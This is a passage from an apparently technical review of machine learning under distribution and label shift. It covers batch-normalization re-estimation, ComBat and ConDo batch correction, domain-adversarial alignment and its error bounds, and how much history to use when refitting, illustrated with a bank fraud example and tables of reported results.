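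To test this on images, Burns and Steinhardt kept only some of the ten classes in CIFAR-10-C, while the network could still predict any of the ten. With a single class left, AdaBN's accuracy fell below 50%. Keeping the stored statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 batch normalization layers prevented most of this drop, even with one class. Keeping them in the first layers did not help.

Early layers respond to edges and colours, which occur in all classes, while late layers respond to features of particular classes. Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) explain the failure geometrically in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*. In late layers, the images of each class form a tight cluster, and the clusters lie in roughly perpendicular directions. If a batch contains only cats, its mean is the centre of the cat cluster, and subtracting it moves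 the cats towards the origin and over the decision boundary. The class that fills the batch loses the most accuracy, because the other classes hardly move in the directions that identify them.

Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, tested re-estimation on three sets of images that change over the years: American school portraits (Yearbook), photographs of products and vehicles (EVIS), and satellite images of land use (FMoW-Time). They presented each set once in mixed order and once sorted by class, which left few classes in each batch. Their method, STAD, freezes the layers that extract features and adapts only the final classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

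| Data | Frozen model | Re-estimated, mixed | Re-estimated, sorted | STAD, mixed | STAD, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 81.3 | 84.5 | 70.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| EVIS | 56.6 | 45.7 | 14.5 | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| FMoW-Time | 68.9 | 67.6 | 10.1 | 68.9 | 86.3 |

Sorting by class is an extreme form of target shift, and it makes STAD's task easier because there are fewer classes to confuse within a batch. But re-estimation also lost accuracy on two of the three data sets when the inputs were in mixed order. On artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, the ranking was reversed, and re-estimation scored 85.4% while STAD scored 77.0%.

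Milder imbalances can also do harm. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026) reports transfers of three networks between three collections of leaf photographs. AdaBN lowered the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.119 for ResNet50 and 0.060 for EfficientNet-B0, but raised it by 0.013 for MobileNetV2. Across the 18 combinations of network and transfer direction, the harm tended to increase with the difference in label proportions (rank correlation 0.62). This is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, because the combinations cover only six transfer directions among the same three collections, which also differ in lighting, background and camera.

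### Limiting the damage

Vianna and colleagues re-estimate only the channels that depend least on the class. Their method, Hybrid-TTN, works as follows:

1. Before deployment, pass the training images of each class through the network. For each channel, measure how far the mean and standard deviation for that class lie from the stored values.
2. Add up these distances for each channel, weighting the classes equally at first.
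3. In each layer, keep the stored statistics for the most sensitive channels and re-estimate the rest. The share of channels with stored statistics rises in a straight line from 0% in the first normalization layer to 100% in the last.
4. Classify the new images, use the predictions to estimate the class proportions, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with those proportions as weights.

On uncorrupted CIFAR-10 batches that contained a single class, the frozen network was 95% accurate. Full re-estimation lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, and Hybrid-TTN lowered it by 8. On the most severely corrupted images, where the frozen network was 59% accurate, full re-estimation lowered accuracy by 42 points, while Hybrid-TTN raised it by 4, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Choosing the channels at random but keeping the rule about depth lowered accuracy on the uncorrupted images by 22 points, so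 most of the improvement over full re-estimation came from sparing the late layers from re-estimation.

They also trained a network on ultrasound images from one hospital to detect fatty liver. The disease appeared in 84% of those images and in 69% of the test images, which came from another institution. Hybrid-TTN had the best median rank of the six methods compared. But when the test images came only from patients with fatty livers, Hybrid-TTN beat the frozen network only if the images were severely corrupted.

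*Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds a small network that uses a measure of class imbalance to adjust the final features and the classifier's weights, leaving the encoder's statistics unchanged. Park and colleagues train this adapter on the original data while simulating three sets of class proportions: those of the training data, equal proportions, and the training proportions in reverse. On new data, they estimate the imbalance from a running average of the model's predictions.

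They tested it on CIFAR-10-C with a model trained on unbalanced classes. In the unbalanced test sets, the most common class had 50 times as many examples as the rarest, and the classes were ranked by frequency either in the same order as in training or in reverse. The table gives accuracy in percent. TENT re-estimates the statistics and also tunes γ and β to make predictions more confident. IABN is a normalization layer designed for unbalanced batches.

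| Method | Same order | Equal classes | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 56.8 | 44.7 | 33.9 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 78.6 | 53.2 | 25.2 |
| TENT | 80.4 | 43.7 | 20.3 |
| TENT with adapter | 80.4 | 53.9 | 30.3 |
| IABN | 76.2 | 62.2 | 49.7 |
| IABN with adapter | 80.6 | 63.3 | 71.6 |

With the classes in reverse order, TENT with the adapter was still less accurate than the frozen model. Adjusting the classifier did not fully make up for the distorted statistics, and the large gain came from combining this adjustment with a more robust normalization layer. The adapter helped TENT much more on a data set where the inputs change from computer-rendered objects to photographs and the class frequencies are reversed. There the frozen model scored 51.5%, the model with re-estimated statistics 49.3%, and TENT with the adapter 73.0%.

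*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) still lists unbalanced labels, small batches and mixtures of different shifts among the reasons why batch normalization makes test-time adaptation unstable. *pFedBBN* (2025) computes a separate mean and variance for each class, using the model's own predictions as labels, and gives every class the same weight in the overall mean, however common the class is.

In the two-Gaussian example, the averages of the cases predicted as −1 and as +1 are about −2.05 and 1.82 after the target shift. Their midpoint is −0.12, so this approach would hardly move the data, whereas using the ordinary mean of −1.5 would move them a long way. Its weakness is that it relies on the classifier's predictions. If the classes stay balanced but an instrument adds 3 to every value, the frozen classifier assigns most of the −1 cases to +1. The midpoint is then 1.4, so a first pass removes less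 than half of the change, though repeated passes would remove more.

Recordings of brain activity pose the same problem, because electrodes pick up a different mixture of signals in every person. In *SPDIM*, Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024) study recentring, which transforms each person's recordings so that their average covariance matrix becomes the identity matrix. Under their model of the signals, they prove that recentring removes the personal mixture if all people have the same label proportions. Otherwise, a term that depends on each person's proportions remains. SPDIM cancels this term with one extra matrix per person, fitted without labels so that individual predictions are confident but vary across the recording.

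In sleep staging, the proportions of sleep stages differ naturally because some people spend more of the night awake or in deep sleep. Among 394 patients, balanced accuracy was 66.3% with one shared centre, 64.9% with recentring for each person, and 69.9% with SPDIM. Among 32 healthy sleepers, recentring raised accuracy from 68.3% to 70.1%, and SPDIM reached 73.5%. Li and colleagues note that noisy recordings can make the extra matrix shift the data in the wrong direction.

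### Batch correction in biology

Biologists often combine measurements from several laboratories, hospitals or experiments, which they call batches. ComBat, originally developed for genomic data, estimates and removes a shift and a scale for every feature in every batch, so it is a form of re-estimation. Hoffmann (2025) notes in *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* that such methods need no labels and little computation. ComBat also shares the weakness of re-estimation when batches contain different kinds of patients or cells.

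Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, created this situation deliberately. To predict age from brain scans, they took people aged 19–26 from one site, 27–40 from a second, 41–60 from a third and 61–79 from a fourth. For comparison, they drew samples with the same age distribution at every site. They built similar pairs of samples for three classification tasks, which they scored by AUC.

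| Task | Unequal sites, uncorrected | Unequal sites, ComBat | Equal sites, uncorrected | Equal sites, ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (mean error, years) | 6.2 | 15.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Dementia or mild impairment (AUC) | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Survival of sepsis patients (AUC) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

When age distributions differed between sites, ComBat removed the differences between young and old along with the differences between scanners, and the model predicted the average age for everyone. ComBat did no harm when the distributions matched, but it helped little.

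Researchers can prevent the loss by giving ComBat each person's label, so that it preserves the variation associated with the label. But they would then need the labels of new patients, which the model is supposed to predict. Nieto and colleagues propose *PrettYharmonize*, a method that doesn't need those labels. It corrects each new case once for every possible label, makes a prediction from each version, and uses a second model to combine the predictions.

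This reduced the age error at unequal sites to 4.1 years. At equal sites the error was 6.3 years, the same as without correction, so the gain may come from the link between site and age. Judging by the spread of ages within each site, guessing the site's average age would give an error of roughly 3.5 years.

ConDo, short for confounded domain adaptation, compares similar samples with each other. Suppose a gene has an expression level of 10 in T cells and 2 in B cells. T cells make up 80% of the first batch and 20% of the second, and the equipment used for the second batch adds 1 to every measurement. The batch averages are 8.4 and 4.6. Matching them raises the second batch by 3.8, although the right correction is to lower it by 1. Comparing the batches within each cell type gives the right correction.

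McCarter (2026), in *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration*, applied this idea to large collections of cells in August 2026. ConDo looks for one transformation,

g(x) = A·x + b,

that makes the distributions of corrected expression levels agree within each cell type. It measures disagreement with a kernel, and gives most weight to types that are common in both batches. In the simpler version, A only rescales each gene, as in ComBat. In the "affine" version it can also mix genes. The transformation is the same for all cells, because a difference in equipment should affect them all alike and because rare types contain too few cells to fit one of their own. It can therefore correct cells whose type is unknown.

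To handle many batches, McCarter starts with the one whose cell types are most clearly separated and adds the others one at a time, always choosing one that shares a cell type with the batches already combined. The test used six collections with 39,000 to 483,000 cells and 11 to 56 batches. The overall score gives 60% of the weight to preserving biological differences and 40% to mixing the batches.

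| Collection | ComBat | ConDo, rescaling | ConDo, affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic kidney disease | 0.764 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| GTEx (many human tissues) | 0.705 | 0.555 | 0.646 |
| Mouse hypothalamus | 0.613 | 0.679 | 0.715 |
| Human immune cells | 0.734 | 0.807 | 0.794 |
| Mouse pancreas | 0.720 | 0.781 | 0.670 |
| Tabula Sapiens (many human organs) | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.702 |

McCarter's main result, that ConDo beats ComBat on five of six collections, depends on choosing the better of ConDo's two versions for each collection after seeing the scores. Either version alone beats ComBat on four. ConDo also received the cell-type labels that the benchmark uses for scoring, while ComBat did not. A fairer comparison is with scANVI, a neural network that uses the same labels but returns a compressed representation instead of corrected gene levels. On the measures that suit both kinds of output,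 the better version of ConDo scored higher than scANVI on four of the six collections.

ConDo outperforms ComBat mainly at preserving biological differences. On the mouse hypothalamus data, its affine version scored 0.753 on this measure against ComBat's 0.524, but it scored lower at mixing the batches (0.658 against 0.747). These scores fit the explanation that ComBat mixes batches partly by erasing real differences in their composition.

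Unlike ordinary re-estimation, ConDo needs some labelled cells in every batch. It may not need many, since the overall scores stayed within about 4% of their original values when McCarter hid up to 75% of the labels and fitted the transformation on the remaining labelled cells. A linear transformation can only partly correct strongly non-linear batch effects.

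## Aligning features class by class

ConDo applies one transformation to every cell, which suits a change in equipment. But features sometimes change differently in each class. If a new strain of flu causes a milder fever, the temperatures of flu patients fall by half a degree while everyone else's stay the same. Rescaling all the readings can't correct this, because it would change the other patients' readings too. Class-by-class alignment applies a separate correction to each label. The new patients are unlabelled, so the method has to estimate the label proportions at the same time.

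### A scale and an offset for each label

The 2013 paper by Zhang and colleagues that named the shifts includes a method for this case. It assumes that the shift multiplies each feature by one constant and adds another, and that both constants may differ between labels. A training row with features x and label y becomes

a(y)·x + b(y)

and counts with the weight w(y), the prior ratio of its label. The method chooses a, b and w together, so that the transformed and weighted training rows reproduce the deployment inputs x′. It minimizes

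‖ (1/n)·Σ_i w(y_i)·K(·, a(y_i)·x_i + b(y_i)) − (1/m)·Σ_j K(·, x′_j) ‖²,

where K is a kernel, as in the matching method for target shift. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 turns one method into the other. The algorithm alternates between solving for the weights and improving the transformation. The analyst then trains a new model on the transformed and weighted rows. The encoder's stored numbers can stay as they are, because the transformation can act on encoded rows.

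The bank's software update turned each reading x into 1.2x + 3 in the same month that fraud rose to 30%, and re-estimating the scaler could not separate the two changes. The new readings are a mixture of 70% legitimate payments, with a mean of 63, and 30% frauds, with a mean of 87. Both groups have a standard deviation of 12. Applying 1.2x + 3 to the old readings in both classes, then weighting frauds by 3 and legitimate payments by 7/9, reproduces this mixture exactly.

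But so does a false solution that moves legitimate payments from 50 to 87, moves frauds from 70 to 63, and puts the fraud rate at 70%. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by penalizing large transformations. The penalty favours the right solution, whose offset is 3 in both classes, over the false one, whose offsets are 27 and −21.

Without a penalty, the answer is unique only if the classes stay distinguishable. Kirchmeyer, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping Conditional Distributions for Domain Adaptation Under Generalized Target Shift*, describe this condition in terms of combinations of each class's transformed training distribution and its deployment distribution. Any set of these combinations, one per class, must be linearly independent. If the weighted training data match the deployment data overall, their difference is a sum of such combinations that equals zero. Independence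 then makes each class's term zero, so every class has the right distribution and share. The two normal distributions in the bank's example fail this condition, because a scale and an offset can turn either into the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on remote-sensing images, training on one area and classifying the land cover in another. The error fell from 20.73% to 11.96%, and from 26.36% to 13.56% when they swapped the areas. Correcting for target shift alone barely helped. This is good evidence that the same classes looked different in the two areas, though it comes from a single pair of areas.

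Scales and offsets suit measurements better than encoded categories. In the bank's conditional shift, the share of frauds in merchant category A falls from 60% to 20%. A scale and an offset can move the target codes of A and B, but 60% of the training frauds will still share one value and 40% the other, so they cannot reproduce a split of 20 to 80. Kirchmeyer and colleagues add that the method works directly on the input features, which may be numerous, and becomes impractical with many labels because each class needs its own linear map.

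### Learning the features to align

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, extended the idea to learned features. They look for components of the data whose distribution given the label matches across the two data sets after suitable scaling and offset, and estimate the change in P(Y) at the same time. A component can be useful even if this distribution changes. For example, temperature still helps identify flu when the fever becomes milder, provided the method can estimate how much milder.

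Most neural methods of the time were simpler and matched the overall distribution of the encoded features across the two data sets. Gong and colleagues warn that the encoded features may still predict the label differently in each data set. The best-known design is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. It has an encoder, a classifier that predicts the label from the encoded features, and a discriminator that predicts which data set an encoded row came from. Training adjusts the encoder to make the classifier accurate on the training data and the discriminator inaccurate. When the discriminator does no better than chance, the two sets of encoded features are hard to tell apart.

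### Why equal overall distributions force errors

If the label proportions differ, this kind of alignment has an unavoidable cost. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a lower bound on the sum of the training error e_P and the deployment error e_Q:

e_P + e_Q ≥ ½ · (d(P_Y, Q_Y) − d(P_Z, Q_Z))².

Here P_Y and Q_Y are the label distributions in the training and deployment data, and P_Z and Q_Z are the corresponding distributions of the encoded features. The distance d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when the label distributions differ at least as much as the feature distributions.

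The proof compares true and predicted labels. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two true label distributions is at most the sum of three distances:

- from true to predicted labels in the training data, which is at most √e_P;
- from predicted labels in the training data to predicted labels in the deployment data, which is at most d(P_Z, Q_Z), because the same classifier computes both sets of predictions from the encoded features;
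- from predicted to true labels in the deployment data, which is at most √e_Q.

Rearranging gives the bound.

When the bank's fraud rate rises from 10% to 30%, the divergence between the label distributions is 0.047. With perfectly aligned features, the two errors must therefore add up to at least 0.023. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not necessarily the tightest, and a direct calculation gives a much higher one. If the encoded features have the same distribution in both data sets, the model flags the same share p of payments in both. Its error is at least |p − 0.1| on the training data and at least |p − 0.3| on the deployment data, so the two errors add up to at least 0.2. This holds even if the raw features identify every fraud. This minimum does not apply to a frozen encoder, because the overall distribution of its features can change with the fraud rate.

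The theorem also holds when the two data sets have separate encoders, so aligning them that way does not avoid the drawback.

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of digit collections with different label proportions. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while training accuracy kept improving. This is what we would expect from the theorem, although the collections also differ in how the digits look.

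### Weighting the training data before aligning them

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, proposed aiming for generalized label shift instead, so that the encoded features Z match within each class but not necessarily overall. Checking this class by class would take deployment labels. A necessary condition does not need them:

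Q(Z) = Σ_y w(y) · P(Z, Y=y).

The bank would weight its training payments by the prior ratios and align the deployment data with this weighted mixture. The condition is also sufficient if each class occupies its own region of the encoded space and that region is the same in both data sets.

If the classes match exactly, the sum of the training and deployment errors is at most twice the highest error rate for any class in the training data. For example, flagging every payment in category A misses 40% of frauds and wrongly flags 20% of legitimate payments. The error is 22% before the bank's pure target shift and 26% after it. The sum is 48%, which is under the limit of 80%.

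The training procedure estimates the weights as it goes:

1. Start with a weight of 1 for every class.
2. Train the encoder, classifier and discriminator for one pass over the data, using the current weights in the comparison between the two data sets.
3. Estimate new weights in much the same way as BBSE.
4. Average the new weights with the old ones, and return to step 2.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested this on standard image collections with fairly balanced classes, and on versions in which they kept only 30% of the training examples from half of the classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

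| Data | No adaptation | DANN | Weighted DANN | Weighted DANN, true ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Digits, unbalanced | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, unbalanced | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-Home, unbalanced | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

VisDA tests adaptation from computer-generated images to photographs. On the unbalanced data, DANN lost much of its advantage over the unadapted model, and weighting restored most of it. Nearly all of the improvement came from weighting the alignment step. With the true ratios, weighting only the classifier's loss raised accuracy on the unbalanced digits from 83.2% to 84.5%, while weighting only the alignment raised it to 94.4%.

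The researchers also created 100 digit tasks by removing parts of some classes, and weighted DANN beat the original on all of them. But every accuracy in the table is the model's best at any point in training, measured on labelled deployment data. They chose this measure to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy falls as training continues, but a bank without new labels could not tell when accuracy was highest.

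### A larger test

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, avoided this problem by using only held-out training data to decide when to stop. They tested 13 adaptation methods on 14 data sets of images, text and tables. The deployment data came from other hospitals, later years or different styles of image, so P(X|Y) changed in fairly natural ways. They then changed the label proportions artificially, drawing them at random at four levels of severity. With two equally common classes, the share of one class would typically vary by about 15 percentage points at the mildest level and 41 at the most severe. Including the original proportions, this gave 560 pairs of training and deployment data, on which they trained more than 30,000 models.

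When the label proportions stayed roughly the same, the adaptation methods often did better than an unadapted model. Under the most severe shift in those proportions, the popular methods generally did worse than the unadapted model on both images and tables, except for Noisy Student on images, which trains a model on its own predictions. On text, DANN deteriorated in the same way, but some other methods were less sensitive to the shift.

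Garg and colleagues added two repairs that work with almost any adaptation method. Before each round of training, the first draws equal numbers of training rows from each class and equal numbers of deployment rows from each predicted class. After training, the second estimates the real class proportions in deployment and uses them to reweight the model's output. Under large shifts in class proportions, the two repairs often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. Without such a shift, they changed it by less than half a point.

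The table gives percent accuracy averaged over all severity levels. The income data are American census records, and the readmission data are hospital records. For the unadapted model, the repair only reweights the output.

| Method | Images | Images, repaired | Income | Income, repaired | Readmission | Readmission, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 68.9 | 69.0 | 77.4 | 80.0 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
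| DANN | 70.9 | 71.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 56.4 | 59.2 |
| CDANN | 71.4 | 72.3 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| AdaBN | 69.7 | 70.9 | – | – | – | – |
| FixMatch | 73.4 | 74.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Noisy Student | 69.7 | 69.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Pseudo-labels | – | – | 78.3 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 57.9 |

CDANN also gives the discriminator the classifier's predictions. FixMatch and pseudo-labelling, like Noisy Student, train on the model's own predictions for the new data.

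For tabular data, these results favour the simplest approach, reweighting the output of the unadapted model. This raised accuracy on the income data by 2.6 points, and the best adaptation method added only 0.8 more. On readmissions, reweighting gained 1.4 points and the best adaptation method a further 0.9. On images, reweighting alone gained almost nothing, while repaired FixMatch was five points better than the unadapted model. This difference makes sense if P(X|Y) changes less from one year's records to the next than from one style of image to another, but the tabular evidence comes from only two data sets.

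The averages combine very different results across data sets. For tumour detection in tissue images from new hospitals, AdaBN with both repairs scored 89.3%, compared with 77.0% for the unadapted model. For satellite images, CDANN lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 60.8%, and the repairs lowered it further, to 55.2%. Balancing relies on the model's predictions for the new data, and those predictions may be poor.

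Weighted alignment did much worse here than in the 2020 paper. Weighting changed DANN's average accuracy on the image data sets from 70.9% to 70.8% and CDANN's from 71.4% to 71.5%. Under severe shifts, the weighted versions often scored below the unadapted model. One difference between the studies is that Tachet des Combes and colleagues made the training data unbalanced, while Garg and colleagues changed the deployment data. Accuracy also changed by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables when Garg and colleagues used deployment labels to decide when to stop training. The theory behind weighted alignment still holds, but someone without deployment labels will probably see smaller gains than the 2020 paper reported.

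### When the wrong classes match

Even with equal label proportions, alignment can pair the wrong classes. Zhao and colleagues give an example with one feature. The training data are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. The deployment data are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ is always right in both data sets. An encoder that adds 1 to negative values and subtracts 1 from positive ones spreads both data sets evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But the label is now 1 in the upper half of that range for the training data and in the lower half for the deployment data. Any classifier is therefore wrong about each encoded value in exactly one of the two data sets, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier that makes no errors on the training data gets every deployment case wrong.

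Half of the labels are 1 in both data sets, so the correct weights are all 1 and weighting the training data does not help. The lower bound is also zero, so it gives no warning. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, call a feature label-flipping if its correlation with a label has opposite signs in the two data sets. A method that matches overall distributions may select such a feature, and without deployment labels the analyst may not notice. Assuming that P(X|Y) has changed only a little would rule out the worst cases, but Garg and colleagues point out that this assumption is hard to verify on real data.

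### Moving the data as little as possible

Kirchmeyer and colleagues use optimal transport to try to avoid false matches. Their method, OSTAR, keeps the encoder fixed and trains a second network to move the encoded training rows. Many combinations of movements and label proportions could reproduce the deployment data, so OSTAR looks for the one with the smallest squared movement, summed over the classes. It then trains a classifier on the moved rows.

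They prove that the solution is unique and matches the right classes under four assumptions:

- The training classes form separate clusters.
- The map with the smallest movement carries each training class as a whole onto one deployment class.
- Pairing every class with its true counterpart takes no more total movement than any other pairing.
- No deployment class has the same distribution as a mixture of the others.

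These assumptions are weaker than generalized label shift, which requires the encoded classes to match already, but the analyst still can't check the true pairing without labels. Suppose fraud stays at 10%, with readings around 70, while legitimate customers switch to a new type of card and their readings move from 50 to 90. The true pairing has a total squared distance of 40² + 0² = 1,600. Moving legitimate payments to 70 and frauds to 90 gives a total of 20² + 20² = 800. Optimal transport minimizes this total, so it selects the second pairing, which implies that every reading has risen by 20 and that 90% of payments are now fraudulent.

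Kirchmeyer and colleagues compared OSTAR with weighted alignment on unbalanced image collections. The full version of OSTAR also retrains the classifier and the encoder to make confident predictions that are spread evenly over the classes. The table gives the average accuracy per class in percent.

| Data | No adaptation | Weighted alignment | OSTAR, fixed encoder | OSTAR, full version | Alignment with true ratios |
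|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.1 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 96.7 | 96.4 |
| VisDA | 42.5 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 58.8 | 55.8 |
| Office-31 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| Office-Home | 50.6 | 54.9 | 54.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 |

With a fixed encoder, OSTAR improved on the unadapted model but scored below weighted alignment on all four collections. The full version scored highest, so its lead depends on the extra step. That step favours equal class proportions, which may have helped on VisDA and the two Office collections, where the researchers unbalanced only the training data. On the digits they unbalanced the deployment data instead, and the full version still scored highest.

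### Using several labelled data sets

An analyst can also guard against false matches by using existing labels. Suppose the bank has labelled payments from several countries and wants to start in a new one. Wu and colleagues look for conditionally invariant components, which are features that help to predict the label and have the same distribution within each class in every country. The bank can check this among the countries with labels, but it has to assume that it also holds in the new one.

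A classifier r that uses only these components can reveal problems with another classifier h. Let D_P and D_Q be the shares of training and deployment rows on which r and h disagree. If the label proportions have not changed, the deployment error of h is at least

(training error of h) + D_Q − D_P − 2 · (training error of r).

For example, suppose h has a training error of 2% and r has one of 5%, and they disagree on 6% of training payments and 40% of new payments. Then h must be wrong on at least 2 + 40 − 6 − 10 = 26% of the new payments. The bank can calculate this without any new labels. If r is inaccurate, the bound becomes too weak to be useful, so Wu and colleagues also apply it only to cases where r is confident.

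The invariant components can also prevent a false match. JointDIP, a method from the same paper, matches the joint distribution of the new features and the invariant components between the training and deployment data. If high values of a feature accompany high values of an invariant component in the training data but low values in the deployment data, JointDIP rejects the feature because the joint distributions differ, even if each variable has the same distribution on its own. JointDIP needs an invariant component closely related to the label, since it uses the component in place of the missing labels.

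A model that relies on invariant components alone tends to be conservative, because it discards useful features that vary between training sets. It also needs enough variety in those sets. In the theoretical model Wu and colleagues analyse, the number of labelled data sets has to grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions in which the classes can move. A bank with data from only two countries could easily mistake a coincidence for an invariant feature.

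### Classes that occur in only one data set

A class that is missing from one of the data sets has no correct match there. If refund abuse first appears after the bank has trained its model, a method that matches all the data will pair it with legitimate payments or stolen-card fraud. The reverse problem arises when a kind of fraud disappears.

*Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (Ren, Guo and Yan, 2026) treats both problems as extreme label shift. Earlier methods try to find the unmatched classes first, by giving them small weights or setting aside rows that lie far from every known class. The second approach assumes that an unmatched class differs more from the shared classes than a shared class differs between the two data sets. Ren and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails, because one shared class can vary by more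 than the distance between an unmatched class and another shared class.

ReOT relies on a weaker, local assumption that close to a cluster of a shared class, other members of that class should be nearer than members of an unmatched class. It uses a form of optimal transport that blocks movement between rows with different labels, which the model has to predict for the deployment data. Rows don't have to send or receive their full weight, so the amount a row exchanges indicates whether its class occurs in both data sets. ReOT aligns only the shared classes. On several image benchmarks, with classes missing from either the training or the deployment data, it generally outperformed earlier methods. Fraud is a harder case because fraudsters often try to make their payments look legitimate, so the local gap between classes that ReOT relies on may be very small.

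## Refitting on newly labelled data

All the repairs so far replace the missing labels with an assumption about the shift. If fraudsters change their habits in no particular pattern, the bank needs new labels to find out which categories the fraud has moved to. In the bank's conditional shift, 29% of payments fall in merchant category A and 10% of all payments are fraudulent. Per 1,000 payments, A might contain 20 frauds, as it does in the example, or 60, which would make its fraud rate 6.9% or 20.7%. If the merchant category is the only feature, the unlabelled payments look the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those payments gives the same answer for both. With 100 labelled payments from A, the bank could tell the cases apart, because the observed rate has a standard error of only 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

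Refitting on even 32 labelled rows can help. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, used census records to predict people's income, whether they had moved house and whether they had public health insurance. They wrote each record out as text and used a frozen language model to turn it into 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network to predict the label from these numbers, first on 20,000 rows from one American state and then on 32 rows from another.

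The extra training helped most where P(Y|X) had changed most. It raised the F1 score for health insurance by 5.4 points on average over the 500 pairs of states with the largest changes, compared with 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs. It made little difference for income. The adapted network also beat XGBoost by 2.2 points on those 500 insurance pairs, but XGBoost did not train on the 32 rows, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the language model.

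New rows are relevant but few, so it is tempting to combine them with the old ones. Let β be the share of new rows in the combined data and α the weight the analyst gives to errors on them. A classical bound that Zeng and colleagues cite contains a noise term proportional to

√(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β))

and a mismatch term proportional to 1 − α. With 32 new rows and 20,000 old ones, using only the new rows (α = 1) removes the mismatch but makes the noise term 25 times as large as it would be if every row had the same weight.

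### How much history to use

A target encoder faces the same trade-off when it averages labels over a window of recent periods. Suppose a category receives n labelled rows per period, and its label rate p drifts as a random walk, so that each period adds an independent step with mean zero and variance s². The average over the last w periods has two sources of error:

- The window holds nw rows, so sampling noise has a variance of p(1 − p)/(nw).
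- The average lags behind the current rate. The i-th most recent step is absent from the w − i oldest periods, so the average misses a fraction (w − i)/w of it. Adding up the squares of these fractions and multiplying by s² gives a variance of about s²w/3.

The expected squared error is therefore close to

p(1 − p)/(nw) + s²w/3.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best window,

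w = √(3p(1 − p)/(ns²)).

With p = 0.1, n = 100 and s = 0.01, this is about five periods, and the typical error is 1.9 percentage points. Windows of three and ten periods do almost as well, with errors of 2.0 and 2.1 points, but a single period gives 3.1 points and twenty periods give 2.7.

The best window depends on the size of the category, so no single window suits the whole table. At the same rate and drift, the best window is 26 periods, or about 100 rows, for a merchant with 4 payments per period, but only one period for a merchant with 2,500.

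If labels arrive d periods late, no row in the window reflects the last d steps, which adds s²d to the squared error. A delay of eight periods raises the typical error in the example from 1.9 to 3.4 points, and changing the window length cannot remove this added error. Labels can also be incomplete. If customers report 60% of frauds in the first week and the bank counts all other payments as legitimate, a constant fraud rate of 10% will look like 6% in the newest data.

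Labels for credit data take especially long to arrive. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) evaluates refitting a model each year on the preceding three years of loans, so the model for 2015 is trained on loans issued from 2012 to 2014. A lender whose loans run for several years would not know in January 2015 how most of the 2014 loans will end.

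The formula also assumes that changes accumulate. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ELBO_TDS*, found otherwise in data from the shopping platform Shopee, where short-term fluctuations were large but stayed within bounds for most users and items. They warn that hourly or daily training can adapt too closely to passing patterns. If a category's rate fluctuates independently around a stable average with variance v, the best forecast is that average, and a window of w periods estimates it with a squared error of

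v/w + p(1 − p)/(nw).

Both terms fall as w grows, so the bank should use all its history. It can find out which model fits by comparing rates from periods increasingly far apart. The squared differences, corrected for sampling noise, grow with the gap under a random walk and level off under bounded fluctuations.

*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares training windows of 100 to 2,000 rows. After a sudden change, the model with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest but eventually performed better. The final system combines models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 rows.

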